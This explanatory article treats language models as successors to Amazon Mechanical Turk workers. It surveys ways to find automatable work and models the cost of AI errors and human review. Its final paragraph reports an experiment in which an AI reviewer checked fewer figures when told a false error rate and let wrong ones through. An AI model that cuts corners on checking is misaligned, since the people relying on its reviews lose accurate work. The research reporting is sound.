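# Finding Work That Language Models Can Automate: The Mechanical Turk Analogy

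## Amazon Mechanical Turk and the comparison with language models

Amazon Mechanical Turk was an online marketplace where companies paid strangers, often a few cents at a time, for small jobs that software could not do. Amazon opened it in November 2005 and closed it on 30 September 2026, the date given in its *FAQs* (2026). Unlike older ways of hiring people, it let a computer program do the hiring. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now do many of the same jobs. People who want to build a product with a language model have drawn a rule of thumb from this resemblance, which is to look for work that people already do by hand in large volume and ask whether a model could do it instead.

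### The automaton and the marketplace

Amazon Mechanical Turk is named after a chess-playing machine that the Hungarian nobleman Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769 and first showed at the court of Empress Maria Theresa in 1770. A life-sized wooden figure in a turban sat behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top. Before each game, Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors to show the audience gears and cogs. A chess master hid inside, on a seat that slid out of view as the doors opened. He followed the game by watching magnets under the board and moved the figure's arm with levers. The Turk, as people called it, was on show for 84 years and beat most of its opponents, including Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that the Turk's occasional mistakes pointed to a person inside, because a true machine would win every game.

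Amazon's Mechanical Turk began as a way to remove duplicate product pages from the company's catalogue. Tens of thousands of them had appeared as Amazon expanded beyond books. IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited* recounts that Amazon's engineers tried to write software to remove them but gave up, calling the problem "insurmountable". A person could easily tell when two pages sold the same product, but Amazon needed a way to organise enough people to check them. Venky Harinarayan, an Amazon manager, proposed having a computer divide the catalogue into small sections, such as a hundred pages of can openers, send each section over the internet to someone at home, and combine the answers. Amazon built a website to do this and paid people a few cents for each duplicate they correctly identified, according to *Artificial Intelligence, With Help From the Humans* (Pontin, 2007).

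The patent on the scheme, *Hybrid machine/human computing arrangement*, dates from 2001 and describes most of the later service. A program specifies the task, how accurate the answers must be, and how long each piece may take and what it may cost. A central server sends the pieces to registered workers, compares their answers and calculates their pay. Each piece should be something that "any human can trivially perform without any special training or education", such as sorting a text into a category or deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In one variant, some of the workers can be computers, which receive the same pieces as the people and return their answers in the same way, although no machine at the time could do most of this work.

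Duplicates were only one of Amazon's problems of this kind. Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, who both worked for the company, described several others in 2006 in the magazine ACM Queue. Merchants supplied conflicting descriptions of the same product, and someone had to decide between them. Software that read scanned Japanese books needed to know whether the text ran down the page or across it. A business directory needed the best of several street photographs for each address. Barr and Cabrera found five properties that such tasks shared:

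- the results were valuable in total, though each one added only a little;
- there were very many of them, often millions;
- a person could do each one with almost no knowledge of the wider project;
- full automation was impossible or too expensive;
- the amount and the type of work changed from day to day, so that Amazon could not match its staff to it.

Other companies had similar work, and Amazon decided to sell them the system. Amazon (2005) announced it as a reversal of the usual arrangement, in which a person makes a request and a computer carries it out. Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, called it "artificial artificial intelligence". He told Pontin that some jobs people find easy are "extraordinarily hard" for software, so the program sends those jobs to a person. The extra "artificial" is a joke about the chess player in the cabinet, because people supply what looks like machine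 intelligence. The phrase was also technically accurate. Barr and Cabrera explained that, from the software's side, the exchange was like any remote procedure call, the ordinary way for one program to get a result from another.

### One task from posting to payment

*Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study*, from Pew Research Center, gives a typical example of a company that has pictures of 200 shop receipts and wants their contents typed out. Of the groups of tasks that Pew found on Mechanical Turk in December 2015, 37% involved getting information from an image, often a receipt, and another 26% involved transcribing audio or video.

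The company is the requester, the party that posts tasks and pays for them. It writes instructions, sets a price of one cent or more per answer, and may admit only people who have passed a test. It deposits the full payment in advance, plus Amazon's fee, which was 10% in 2006. Its program then sends the tasks to the marketplace. The request includes a title, the reward and the number of people who should answer, according to *create-hit*, a page of Amazon's technical documentation. Each receipt is now a microtask, a job of seconds or minutes that needs no knowledge of the larger project. Amazon called this a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT.

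The people who do these jobs are called crowd workers. A worker looks through the list, accepts a receipt, types out what it says and submits the result, and the site then offers the next one. If the worker doesn't submit it within the time limit, the receipt becomes available to others, as Amazon's *FAQs* explained. Fifty or a hundred strangers may share the 200 receipts. The requester's program collects the answers, and if the requester asked for several on the same receipt, the program can keep the one that most workers gave. The requester then has 30 days to approve the work, which releases the payment, or reject it, in which case the worker gets nothing.

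Rejection was serious for workers because their approval rating affected which tasks they could take. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to reject only work that showed no effort, and noted that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating". Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people had at one time signed up. Kauffman is a former worker who, like many others, relied on the site as a full-time job, though the pay was poor. Pew found that 61% of the tasks in a typical week offered ten cents or less, and IEEE Spectrum cites a 2017 paper that put the median wage at about two dollars an hour.

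### The analogy

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to text. A software developer can use one much as a requester used Mechanical Turk. The developer's program sends the model written instructions and an item to work on, and the model returns an answer for a small fee. The model has no information about the company beyond what the request contains. Work that companies once sent to crowd workers, or could have sent to them, is therefore a candidate for a language model.

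Much of this work was never assigned to anyone. Amazon observed that before Mechanical Turk, companies either hired a large temporary workforce for such tasks or left them undone. Barr and Cabrera explained that managing the workers often cost more than the finished work was worth. Searching only existing jobs for candidates will therefore miss some.

The programmer Simon Willison stated the analogy in February 2025, after trying a tool by Evangelos Lamprou that sorts the lines of a file by any criterion a user can describe. One of Lamprou's examples sorts a list of names by how well they would suit a pet monkey. No formula exists for that, so the tool gives the model two lines at a time and has it choose the one that fits the description better, answering only "Line A" or "Line B". An ordinary sorting routine repeats the question until the list is in order. Another programmer, Cole Kurashige,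 remarked that he had once done something similar with Mechanical Turk. A requester could have posted Lamprou's question there unchanged as a microtask in 2008. Willison concluded that the methods people had worked out for the marketplace more than a decade earlier could suggest uses for language models.

The old task lists are a sensible place to look because language models have changed only one of Barr and Cabrera's five properties, that the work is impossible or expensive to automate. A task that was plentiful, self-contained, irregular in supply and worth doing in bulk in 2006 still is. Someone has usually written instructions for it, too.

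Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, collected the instructions that other researchers had written for crowd workers and divided them into 61 tasks. People who read the instructions answered more than 96% of a sample of questions correctly. The team then trained a language model on some of the tasks and tested it on others it hadn't seen. The model did 19% better with the instructions than without them, but still did far worse than people.

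Three years later, Xu, Kordi and colleagues (2024), in *Tur[k]ingBench*, set a harder test with 158 task pages from Mechanical Turk. The model had to work as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps, here by clicking and typing in a web page. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did much better than chance but fell well short of the best possible score.

Models have improved a great deal since both tests. The second was also a strict test of whether a model could replace crowd workers, because an average page had more than fifteen fields to fill in and the layout added to the difficulty. A company could leave out the web page and send the text and the question straight to the model. However, Xu and colleagues scored the answers against those of crowd workers, who were sometimes wrong, so a high score would have shown only that a model agreed with the crowd.

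### Where the two match and where they differ

Crowd workers and language models are most alike in that both learn a task from a page of instructions and a few examples. *LMTurk*, by Zhao, Mi and colleagues, treats language models as crowd workers for this reason, describing both as "few-shot learners". If the requester forgets to write something down, neither the worker nor the model has it.

A Mechanical Turk worker who accepts one receipt doesn't know what the company did with the last batch or which mistakes its accountants care about. A language model also starts every request without this history unless the developer supplies it. The worker has some advantage, since a person who has typed out fifty receipts has probably noticed that one shop prints the tax on a separate line. A model that receives them in fifty separate requests can't carry that detail from one request to the next.

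The quality of work varies among both Mechanical Turk workers and language models, and requesters never assumed it would be good. Amazon let them test workers against an answer key before admitting them, and it kept statistics on each worker's past work. A developer can give a model the same test and grade it with the same key.

The most obvious differences are in speed and price. Pew Research Center reported that workers finished popular Mechanical Turk tasks within hours, while other tasks stayed on the site for months. A model usually answers a short question in seconds, and a developer can send thousands of questions at once. Requesters on Mechanical Turk had to pay at least one cent per answer, before Amazon's fee, and a model can often answer a short question about a text for less. These advantages help most with the irregular demand that led Amazon to build the marketplace.

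When fifty people type out two hundred receipts, they make different mistakes. A model that misreads a certain style of date will probably misread it on every receipt where it occurs, and running the same model again may well repeat the error. This makes the model's mistakes easier to fix once someone notices the pattern, but more damaging until then. Crowd work can also become less varied. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that workers often use language models themselves, which can make their output more alike.

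Finally, with a language model there is nobody to hold responsible. Amazon's designers counted accountability among the main problems they had to solve, so they gave each worker an identity, a record and a reason to protect it. This accountability was limited, since requesters knew the workers only by number, but a careless worker could lose the payment and, eventually, access to better tasks. A worker who found the instructions confusing could write to the requester or return the task without harming their rating. A model has no earnings or reputation to lose, and the developer normally pays for wrong answers as well as right ones. The developer also has to instruct the model to hand back the receipts it cannot read, and then check that it does.

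Each task in Amazon's catalogue was worth very little, so a single mistake usually cost very little. This is partly why Mechanical Turk could tolerate anonymous workers of uneven quality. The analogy can identify work that has the right form for a model, but it doesn't show that a model is suitable for such work when one wrong answer is expensive.

### A different use of the phrase

In *AI, networks and Mechanical Turks* (2025), the technology analyst Benedict Evans uses the name differently. He argues that any consumer internet service with enough users becomes partly a Mechanical Turk, because it draws conclusions from what they do. Amazon can recommend bubble wrap to someone who buys packing tape because many earlier customers bought both, but it doesn't know why they did. A language model might infer that the customer is moving house and suggest home insurance, a connection that Amazon's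 sales records would probably never show. Evans concludes that a new company may no longer need millions of its own users to make good recommendations, since it can rent that knowledge from whoever runs the model.

The people in Evans's version receive no instructions or pay, and most of them are simply shopping. A model replaces the data they leave behind, and the question for a company is how many users it needs. A requester on Amazon's marketplace, by contrast, had a written task, a price for it and a way to reject bad work. A developer needs all three to judge whether a model could take over the job.

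## How people search for work to automate

Old Mechanical Turk tasks are one place to look for work that a language model could do, but most work was never split into microtasks or priced on a marketplace. To find candidates in an ordinary office, one can test whether an outsider could do the work at all, start with work that companies already buy from suppliers, split jobs into lists of tasks, or look for useful work that nobody does because hiring people to do it would cost too much. These methods often lead to different candidates in the same office.

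### The outsourcing test

In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2024) argues that when a language model saves someone no time, the task may be hard to delegate to anyone, though people often conclude that the model isn't intelligent enough. To check, he suggests imagining a person who works for free, has amnesia and communicates only by email. If that person couldn't help either, the model's intelligence is not the obstacle.

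Because the helper is free, price drops out of the question. The amnesia matches the model's lack of memory between requests, and the email limits the helper to what the sender has written down or attached. A reader can run the test alone:

1. Choose a task, such as copyediting a draft.
2. Write the email that would hand it over, including everything a stranger would need to know.
3. Answer the email as if you had forgotten writing it, and do nothing that a remote worker couldn't do.
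4. Compare the time this took, including the time to check the reply, with the time you normally spend on the task.

If handing the task over takes longer than doing it, even a free helper is too expensive.

Branwen also suggests that a person who can't think how to spend $1,000 a month on AI try spending it on a remote assistant instead. Any tasks that the assistant does usefully become a private set of tests for language models. If there are none, that explains why the models seemed useless too. Delegating is a skill, and some agencies make new clients take a short course in it before assigning them an assistant.

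His own example is a short essay on why cats suddenly bite people who are stroking them. He valued the finished essay at about $100, and the feedback he got from several models at less than 5% of that. He thought the models of 2024 could probably have written it if they had been given his notes, his earlier essays as a guide to style, and a way to edit his website's files, none of which were available in a chat window. He would have paid $100 to type one sentence and see the finished addition ten seconds later, and he had perhaps ten such ideas a month.

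The email condition is out of date. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) describes a current AI system as an agent that browses the web and works in a person's office software with that person's permission. Such an agent can look up a document that the sender forgot to attach, so the imaginary helper should now have a login as well as an email address. The helper's amnesia still matters as much as before, because a login doesn't give it access to information that nobody wrote down.

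A task that passes the test is only a candidate for automation, because a model may fail at something a person can do. The test can also reject good candidates when speed matters. For example, a model that translates immediately might help in a conversation where a free human translator who replies the next day would not.

### Work that companies already buy

Work that a company already outsources has passed a version of Branwen's test in practice. In Sequoia Capital's *Services*, published in March 2026, Julien Bek, a partner at the venture capital firm, recommended starting with such work. In his main example, a company might pay $10,000 a year for QuickBooks, an accounting program, and $120,000 for an accountant to close the books, or complete the records for a period. A start-up that sells a better program competes for the $10,000, while one that closes the books itself competes for the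 $120,000. Bek adds that a better model could make a separate tool unnecessary but makes a finished service cheaper to provide.

He divides work into intelligence and judgement. Intelligence, in his sense, means applying rules, however complicated. Medical billing is an example, because it consists largely of translating a doctor's notes into codes from a standard set of about 70,000. Judgement depends on experience and taste. Turning a specification into software is mostly intelligence, and deciding which feature to build next is judgement.

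A founder who follows Bek's approach would list the services that companies in an industry outsource, estimate how much of each is rule-following, and start with one that is widely outsourced and mostly rule-bound. The start-up would sell the finished result, such as a drafted confidentiality agreement. Later it would move towards work that clients' own employees do and that needs more judgement.

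Bek gives three reasons for starting with outsourced work: the client has already accepted that outsiders can do it, has a budget for it, and is used to paying for a result. The contract therefore specifies much of what a requester on Mechanical Turk had to decide for each batch, namely what counts as finished and how much to pay for it. The client can also change suppliers (a "vendor swap", in Bek's terms) without reorganising its staff (a "reorg").

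Bek invests in companies of this kind. 20VC's *Julien Bek* (2026) names Rillet and Tacto among those he has worked with at Sequoia, and his article presents both as promising examples. The article also mentions Rogo and Harvey, which are on Sequoia's own lists of its investments, and ends by inviting founders to contact him. His reasons for starting with outsourced work don't depend on his figures, which call for caution. For instance, he estimates that 80–90% of the work underlying tax advice is intelligence, but doesn't explain how anyone would measure that.

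It is also hard for an outsider to tell which work follows rules and which needs judgement. Closing the books follows rules except when a transaction fits none of them. An accounting firm handles such cases without the client noticing, and its fee covers this work and some of the responsibility for mistakes. A start-up that takes over the contract takes on both. A contract also shows only that some outside firm can do the work, but not whether a model can, so researchers have tested models on real freelance projects.

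### Lists of tasks

The AI researcher Andrew Ng looks at employees' jobs as well as contractors'. The procedure in Ng's *Which AI Applications Should You Build?* has three steps:

1. Break each job in the company into tasks.
2. Examine each common task to see whether AI could do it or help with it.
3. Estimate what that would be worth.

O\*NET, an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, provides ready-made lists of tasks, with 17 for computer programmers and 30 for radiologists. Ng argues that people considering automating a profession go straight to its most distinctive task, such as reading X-rays, and overlook others that may be easier, such as taking a patient's history. For programmers, writing documentation may be easier to automate than writing code. He finds the O\*NET lists "a bit generic" and recommends finding out what the particular company's employees do.

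Researchers have applied the same idea to the whole economy. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated the 19,265 tasks in O\*NET, using both human raters and GPT-4. They called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. Each task went into one of three classes:

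- no exposure;
- direct exposure, where a chatbot alone would be enough;
- indirect exposure, where someone would first have to build additional software around the model.

An occupation's score depends on how much indirect exposure counts. If a job has ten equally important tasks, two directly exposed and four indirectly exposed, its score is 20% when only direct exposure counts, 60% when both count in full, and 40% when indirect exposure counts half, which was the team's usual choice. Across all tasks, about 15% were directly exposed, and between 47% and 56% were exposed when tasks that need additional software counted in full.

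On that widest measure, GPT-4 gave accountants and auditors 100%, and the human raters gave tax preparers 100%. Such a score means that software might halve the time for every task on the list. An accountant would still do the work, though a founder could easily read the score as meaning that the whole job can be automated. The scores also leave out the cost of the software and how much damage a wrong answer would do.

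Some builders still used the scores to look for work to automate. *LLM Leverage* (2023) repeated the exercise with GPT-3.5 and subtracted direct exposure from total exposure. This left the exposure that depended on a new product being built, which was highest in finance and insurance. Manufacturing rose to second place when the analysis also accounted for each industry's output.

This remainder is also the least certain part of the scores. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate the tasks again, with news reports and research on current AI for reference. The newer models put only 12–24% of tasks in the indirect class, compared with 41.4% in the 2023 ratings. The team then adjusted the combined ratings to fit records of how people use the AI model Claude, and counted the American workers whose occupations score above 50%. With indirect exposure at half weight, their share is 23.0%,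 compared with 27.7% under the 2023 ratings. The new ratings give 8.6 million workers instead of 5.5 million if indirect exposure counts for nothing, and 45.0 million instead of 74.1 million if it counts in full. A policy analyst can report all of these figures, but a founder who wants to know whether a particular product would work learns little from a class on which the raters disagree so much.

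Another difficulty is that a list of tasks may not reflect how people really work. Eloundou and colleagues warned that most of their analysis fails if the list doesn't. Their raters also knew little about many of the occupations. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, point out that such lists leave out unwritten knowledge and the connections between tasks. They cite a model of production by Demirer and colleagues in which AI takes over runs of neighbouring steps, so the value of automating one step depends on the steps before and after it. O\*NET also has no separate category for data workers, the people who prepare material for training AI, so someone who searched it for work to automate could have missed much of what people did on Mechanical Turk.

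Records of what people already use AI for can correct some of this. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*, models could in theory speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, but only 33% showed an effect in practice. The remaining tasks may be an opportunity, or people may have tried using AI for them and given up. Mouchel and colleagues point out that records of Claude use don't cover work done with other companies' products.

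### Work that nobody does

Companies still leave useful work undone because paying people to do it would cost too much, as they did before Mechanical Turk. Bek writes that most large companies negotiate seriously with only the top 20% of their suppliers, because it isn't worth paying people to deal with the rest. He says companies lose 2–5% of what they spend on purchasing to contract leakage, which happens when purchases don't follow the agreed terms. A start-up that did this work wouldn't have to displace an existing provider.

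Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described a much larger case in a 2025 interview that Patel published as *Mark Zuckerberg*. Almost three and a half billion people use Meta's services every day, and they can write to the company for help but can't phone it. Zuckerberg said that staffing phone support would cost $10 billion or $20 billion a year, so Meta had never seriously considered it. If AI could handle 90% of the calls and pass the rest to people, the cost might fall to a tenth and the service might become worthwhile. Meta would then probably employ more support staff than it does now, because nobody currently answers such calls.

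A tenth of Zuckerberg's estimate is $1–2 billion a year. The service would cost that little only if the AI cost almost nothing and the calls that reached people were no longer than average. Those calls would probably be the difficult ones, and if they took twice as long, the staff would cost $2–4 billion. Zuckerberg was describing what might be possible within three to five years, and gave no results from a working service.

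A company can search for undone work by listing what it would do if labour were free and then asking why nobody does it. *Some prompts I found interesting when brainstorming LLM startups* gives the example of a job that is worth $5 to a customer but takes a person an hour. It also lists reasons why nobody sells such a service. There may be too little money in it, customers may not trust a stranger, the job may take too long to explain, finding someone may be too much trouble, or training them may take too long for the pay. A cheap model removes the problem of too little money, and perhaps those of finding and training someone. The customer still has to explain the job, and may be just as reluctant to give private papers to a software company as to a stranger.

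Another approach is to look for work that people do only where wages are low. In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg said that many businesses in Thailand and Vietnam pay people to sell and answer questions through messaging apps. He said this was less common in richer countries partly because labour costs more there. A founder can at least see that customers in the lower-wage countries use the service.

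Undone work usually comes with no evidence of its value. Bek counts having no budget to justify as an advantage of such work, although he recommends outsourced work partly because a budget exists. Without a budget, nobody has agreed to pay for the work, and it may be undone because it isn't worth doing. There is also no finished work to compare a model's answers with. Paying a person to do a small sample, even at a loss, would provide some evidence of value and reference answers.

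### An example: supplier invoices

Suppose a company buys $40 million of goods and services a year and receives 2,000 invoices a month by email. Two clerks type in the details, match each invoice to the order and the delivery record, and assign the cost to an account. If something doesn't match, they ask a colleague or the supplier. A manager approves the payment. Nobody checks the price on every line against the contract, because that would take too long.

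| Step | Outsourcing test | Outsourced-work rule | Task list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type in the details | Passes | Later, because employees do it | Good candidate |
| Match order and delivery | Passes if the records are attached | Later | Needs a connection to company records |
| Assign to an account | Passes once the rules are written down | Later | Good candidate |
| Resolve a mismatch | Often fails | Later | Easy to overlook |
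| Approve payment | Fails | Stays with the manager | Poor candidate |
| Check every price against the contract | Passes if the contract is attached | Not found, because nobody sells it to the company | Not found, because it is nobody's task |

A search for undone work would begin with the last row and ignore the others.

The clerks' knowledge accounts for much of the disagreement. A clerk may remember that a certain supplier always bills a large delivery in two parts, so the first invoice looks wrong but isn't. A helper with amnesia would question that invoice every month until someone wrote the explanation down. Anyone writing a task list might never learn this, because "resolve mismatches" is a single line whether it takes the clerks ten minutes a day or half their time. Ng's advice to study the actual employees matters most here.

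If an outside bookkeeping firm did the same job, the outsourced-work rule would give a different result. The best place to begin would be the whole process up to the manager's approval, including mismatches, because a start-up could offer to replace the contract, even though the invoices would be just as hard to process. Bek's rule is about how easily a founder can sell a service, so it is much less useful to a manager who wants to help the company's own clerks.

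Bek's range for contract leakage covers all purchasing losses, including some that no invoice would reveal, and it comes from an investor in Tacto, which sells purchasing software. If the range applied to this company, the company would be losing between $800,000 and $2 million a year, far more than two clerks are likely to earn, and price checking would look like the best choice by a wide margin. To test this, the company could pay someone to check 200 old invoices by hand before it built anything.

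### The case against copying existing work

Branwen doubts that searching existing companies will turn up much work to automate. They have few "AI-shaped holes" because they organised themselves around the people they could hire, and a company with large gaps that only an AI could fill would have gone out of business long ago. He thinks major technologies take decades to show their full effect partly because new organisations have to replace old ones.

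Mechanical Turk was an exception because its requesters had already divided the work into microtasks, which were suited to a language model long before one could do them. In most offices nobody has divided the work this way, so after finding a suitable task, someone still has to separate it from the rest.

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) objects to the aim of copying people at all. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. The trap is mainly that workers replaced by machines lose their bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. But Brynjolfsson, an economist, also argues that copying people produces less value than helping them do something new. In his example, if the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to making pots, the Greeks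 would have had plenty of leisure and free pots, but no modern medicine. Similarly, Amazon would have gained little by putting robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops, and instead changed how people find and buy books.

These examples are persuasive about where wealth came from, but they rely on hindsight. In 1994 an online bookshop was one untested idea among many, and Brynjolfsson offers no procedure for picking the good ones. He also explains that businesses prefer to replace one task at a time because they already know the task is useful, can measure whether the machine does it better, and don't have to change everything around it. These advantages matter to a small company that can afford only one attempt.

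Ng accepts that looking for tasks humans already do tends to miss applications that no human performs, but he replies that doing the same thing 10,000 times faster and more cheaply can change a business. Email automated the delivery of messages, and this changed what people wrote and how often.

In *From AI Experiments to AI Products* (2026), Ng illustrates what such a change requires with a bank where an employee spends an hour on the preliminary approval of each loan. An AI system could do it in ten minutes. If nothing else changes, the bank saves a little labour and the applicant still waits a week. If the bank redesigns the process so that the applicant gets a decision in ten minutes, it has a better product and can attract more customers. It then has to advertise the loan differently, take applications digitally, and prepare the later stages for more applications. Ng therefore concedes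 a good deal to Brynjolfsson, since most of the gain comes from the redesign. But Ng still defends starting from existing tasks, because the bank found its new product by looking at a task that an employee already did.

Speed helps the bank because a customer is waiting. If a contract gives the company thirty days to pay, the supplier gains nothing when the company reads the invoice in ten seconds. A faster check helps the company if it becomes cheap enough to run on every invoice line before payment, because the company can then correct a wrong price with an email instead of claiming a refund.

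## What it costs to replace a worker once errors are counted

A model usually costs much less per task than a person. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents built on two models of the time cost $0.94 and $2.39. Those prices exclude the work of checking the results and the damage from mistakes that a reviewer misses. If a person at the same rate spent a tenth of the original time on a review, the review alone would cost more than either agent. To find out whether a model saves money, a company needs the cost per item with errors included, which is the price of doing the item, plus the price of checking and redoing it, plus the expected loss from errors that remain.

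### One item without a check

If nobody checks the work, each item costs

c + eL

where c is the price of doing it, e is the error rate (the share of finished items that are wrong by the buyer's standard) and L is the average loss from an error that nobody catches.

Take the supplier invoices again, with invented figures. A clerk processes an invoice for $5 and gets 2% of them wrong. A model charges $0.50 and gets 4% wrong. The model saves $4.50 on each invoice but makes two more errors per hundred, so it is cheaper only while

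L < (human price − model price) ÷ (model error rate − human error rate) = $4.50 ÷ 0.02 = $225.

Suppose an uncaught error costs $500, perhaps because the company overpays and never gets the money back. The clerk then costs $5 + 0.02 × $500 = $15 per invoice, and the model costs $0.50 + 0.04 × $500 = $20.50. If the model's errors were no more frequent or costly than the clerk's, the model would be cheaper however much an error cost.

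Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this threshold the break-even defect cost and measures it in minutes. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix later. A manager who doesn't know exactly how long an error takes to fix may still know whether it takes more or less than ten hours.

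The break-even loss is very sensitive to the error rates. It doubles to $450 if the model gets 3% of invoices wrong instead of 4%. A trial of 200 invoices is too small to settle a one-point difference. The clerk would make about four mistakes and a model with a 4% error rate about eight, and even that larger gap could easily be luck.

### Putting a price on an error

The loss from an error is harder to estimate than the price. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) define this loss as the most a user would pay to avoid one error, and estimate it for medical diagnosis. They assume that a malpractice suit costs $500,000, two thirds of suits follow a real error, doctors face one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, and one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. Under these assumptions, one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 leads to a justified suit, so the average error costs about $333. They also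 give a rounder estimate of $1,000.

Both figures count only what the doctor's side pays. A patient whose cancer was missed would put the loss far higher, and most such patients never sue. If a company likewise counts only what it pays for its errors, automation will look cheaper to it than to its customers.

Even a modest loss per error makes the model's own price unimportant. Zellinger and Thomson used hard mathematics questions to compare models that reason at length before answering with cheaper ones that don't. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question, but they were more economical overall once an error cost more than $0.20, or $0.01 according to the paper's abstract. Having a person redo a five-minute task costs more than either amount. They advise using the most capable model available, and the invoice example supports this. At a $500 loss per error, a model priced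 at $1.50 per invoice that got 3% wrong would cost $16.50 per invoice in total, $4 less than the one priced at $0.50.

### Adding a check

Now suppose someone checks every item. The check costs v and catches a share s of the errors, and a person redoes each item caught, correctly, at the human price h. The cost per item becomes

c + v + e(sh + (1 − s)L).

The bracket is the average cost of an error, which is the price of redoing the item if the reviewer catches it and the full loss if not. With a $1 check and a $500 loss, the costs per invoice are:

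| Who does the work | No check | Check catches 20% of errors | Check catches 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $15.00 | $14.02 | $8.08 |
| Model | $20.50 | $17.54 | $5.66 |

The same model costs more than the worker with a poor check but becomes cheaper once the reviewer catches more than about 56% of errors, as happens with a good check. The good check also raises the break-even loss from $225 to $1,105, which makes the model suitable for work where mistakes cost nearly five times as much.

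The good check saves money on the model's invoices only if an uncaught error costs more than about $36. It would waste money on a product label worth a few cents.

The formula leaves out false alarms, where the reviewer rejects a correct item and someone redoes it. If that happened to 5% of the model's correct invoices, it would add about $0.24 to each. The formula also assumes that redone items are always correct. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use a similar calculation but let the person redoing the item err at the usual rate, which here would add $0.32 to the model's cost with the good check. Neither change reverses the result.

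### What a good check costs

Reviewers usually find more errors the longer they check, but they find fewer with each additional minute. Lijo describes this with a formula from wartime search theory. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix once found, and 600 minutes to fix if it goes undetected. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of the model's drafts contain an error.

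Above that threshold, a worker who knows the model's error rate and checks for the best length of time ends up with a final error rate of 0.85%, however good the model is. A better model makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the worker checks less. Cutting the model's error rate to a tenth saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, provided the rate stays above the threshold. The exact figures depend on the formula for how people find errors, and Lijo found that they change under other assumptions.

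Checking can absorb most of the time that a model saves. OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks in *GDPval* (2025), its test of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that once an expert reviews every result and redoes the failures, the paper's own figure for GPT-5 is a speedup of between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Even if every result were right, review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times. A better model raises that limit only if people can safely review its work faster or leave some of it unreviewed.

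To skip checking altogether, a company needs evidence that the error rate is low enough, and it can get that evidence only by checking. In Lijo's example, it would take 352 error-free drafts in a row, all for the same kind of work, to be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) treat the cost of checking as the main limit on automation across the economy. They expect computing power to keep making work cheaper to automate, while checking still takes people's time. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the result was good, divided by the checker's experience. That time can range from milliseconds, for finding out whether code compiles, to years, for finding out whether a start-up was a good investment. They argue that chatbots, images and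 short pieces of code spread first because users could judge the results in seconds.

Nobody has measured these quantities for actual tasks. A checker who waits three years for an answer does other work in the meantime, but Catalini and colleagues count the delay because someone remains liable throughout it. That makes sense for a loan, where a bad decision may stay hidden for years, but much less for an invoice that a clerk can compare with a contract today. They also note that experienced checkers' speed may not make up for their higher pay, and that companies that automate junior work stop training the people who would later do the checking.

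A second model could do the checking for a few cents, but Catalini and colleagues warn that models tend to have the same blind spots. That lowers the share of errors the second model catches. If this check cost $0.05 and caught 20% of the first model's errors, an invoice would cost $16.59, almost three times as much as with the good $1 check.

### Reviewers who stop looking

Even a good reviewer may become less careful over time. As *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) notes, researchers have known since the 1980s that automation reduces the effort of doing a job but increases the need for oversight. Someone who reviews the model's invoices sees 24 correct ones for every wrong one, and can save time by approving them all without checking them.

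Huang and colleagues show that a better language model can lead to more errors even when reviewers are neither lazy nor too trusting. In their model, a worker decides how carefully to check by weighing the effort against their own losses from errors, not the employer's. Suppose checking an invoice takes $1 worth of effort and catching an error saves the reviewer $20 worth of trouble. If the language model gets 10% of invoices wrong, a check that catches 80% of the errors is worth $1.60 to the reviewer, who therefore checks, and 2% of invoices go out wrong. If a better language model gets only 4% wrong, the same check is worth $0.64, so the reviewer stops checking and 4% of invoices go out wrong, twice as many as before.

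The cost per invoice rises when a reviewer catches fewer of the model's errors, but a manager who sees fewer invoices sent back could easily conclude that the model has improved. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors sends back 3.2 invoices per hundred, at a cost of $5.66 per invoice. If the reviewer catches only 20%, the number sent back falls to 0.8 and the cost rises to $17.54. To tell a worse reviewer from a better model, the company can add invoices with known mistakes to the pile and count how many the reviewer finds.

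Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Lijo cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that gave consultants a task chosen to look ordinary but be slightly beyond what the model did well. Those given the model finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Lijo cautions that they may have trusted the model too much or simply had little to lose. In his own experiment, another AI model reviewed briefs containing nine figures each. When he told it that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate.

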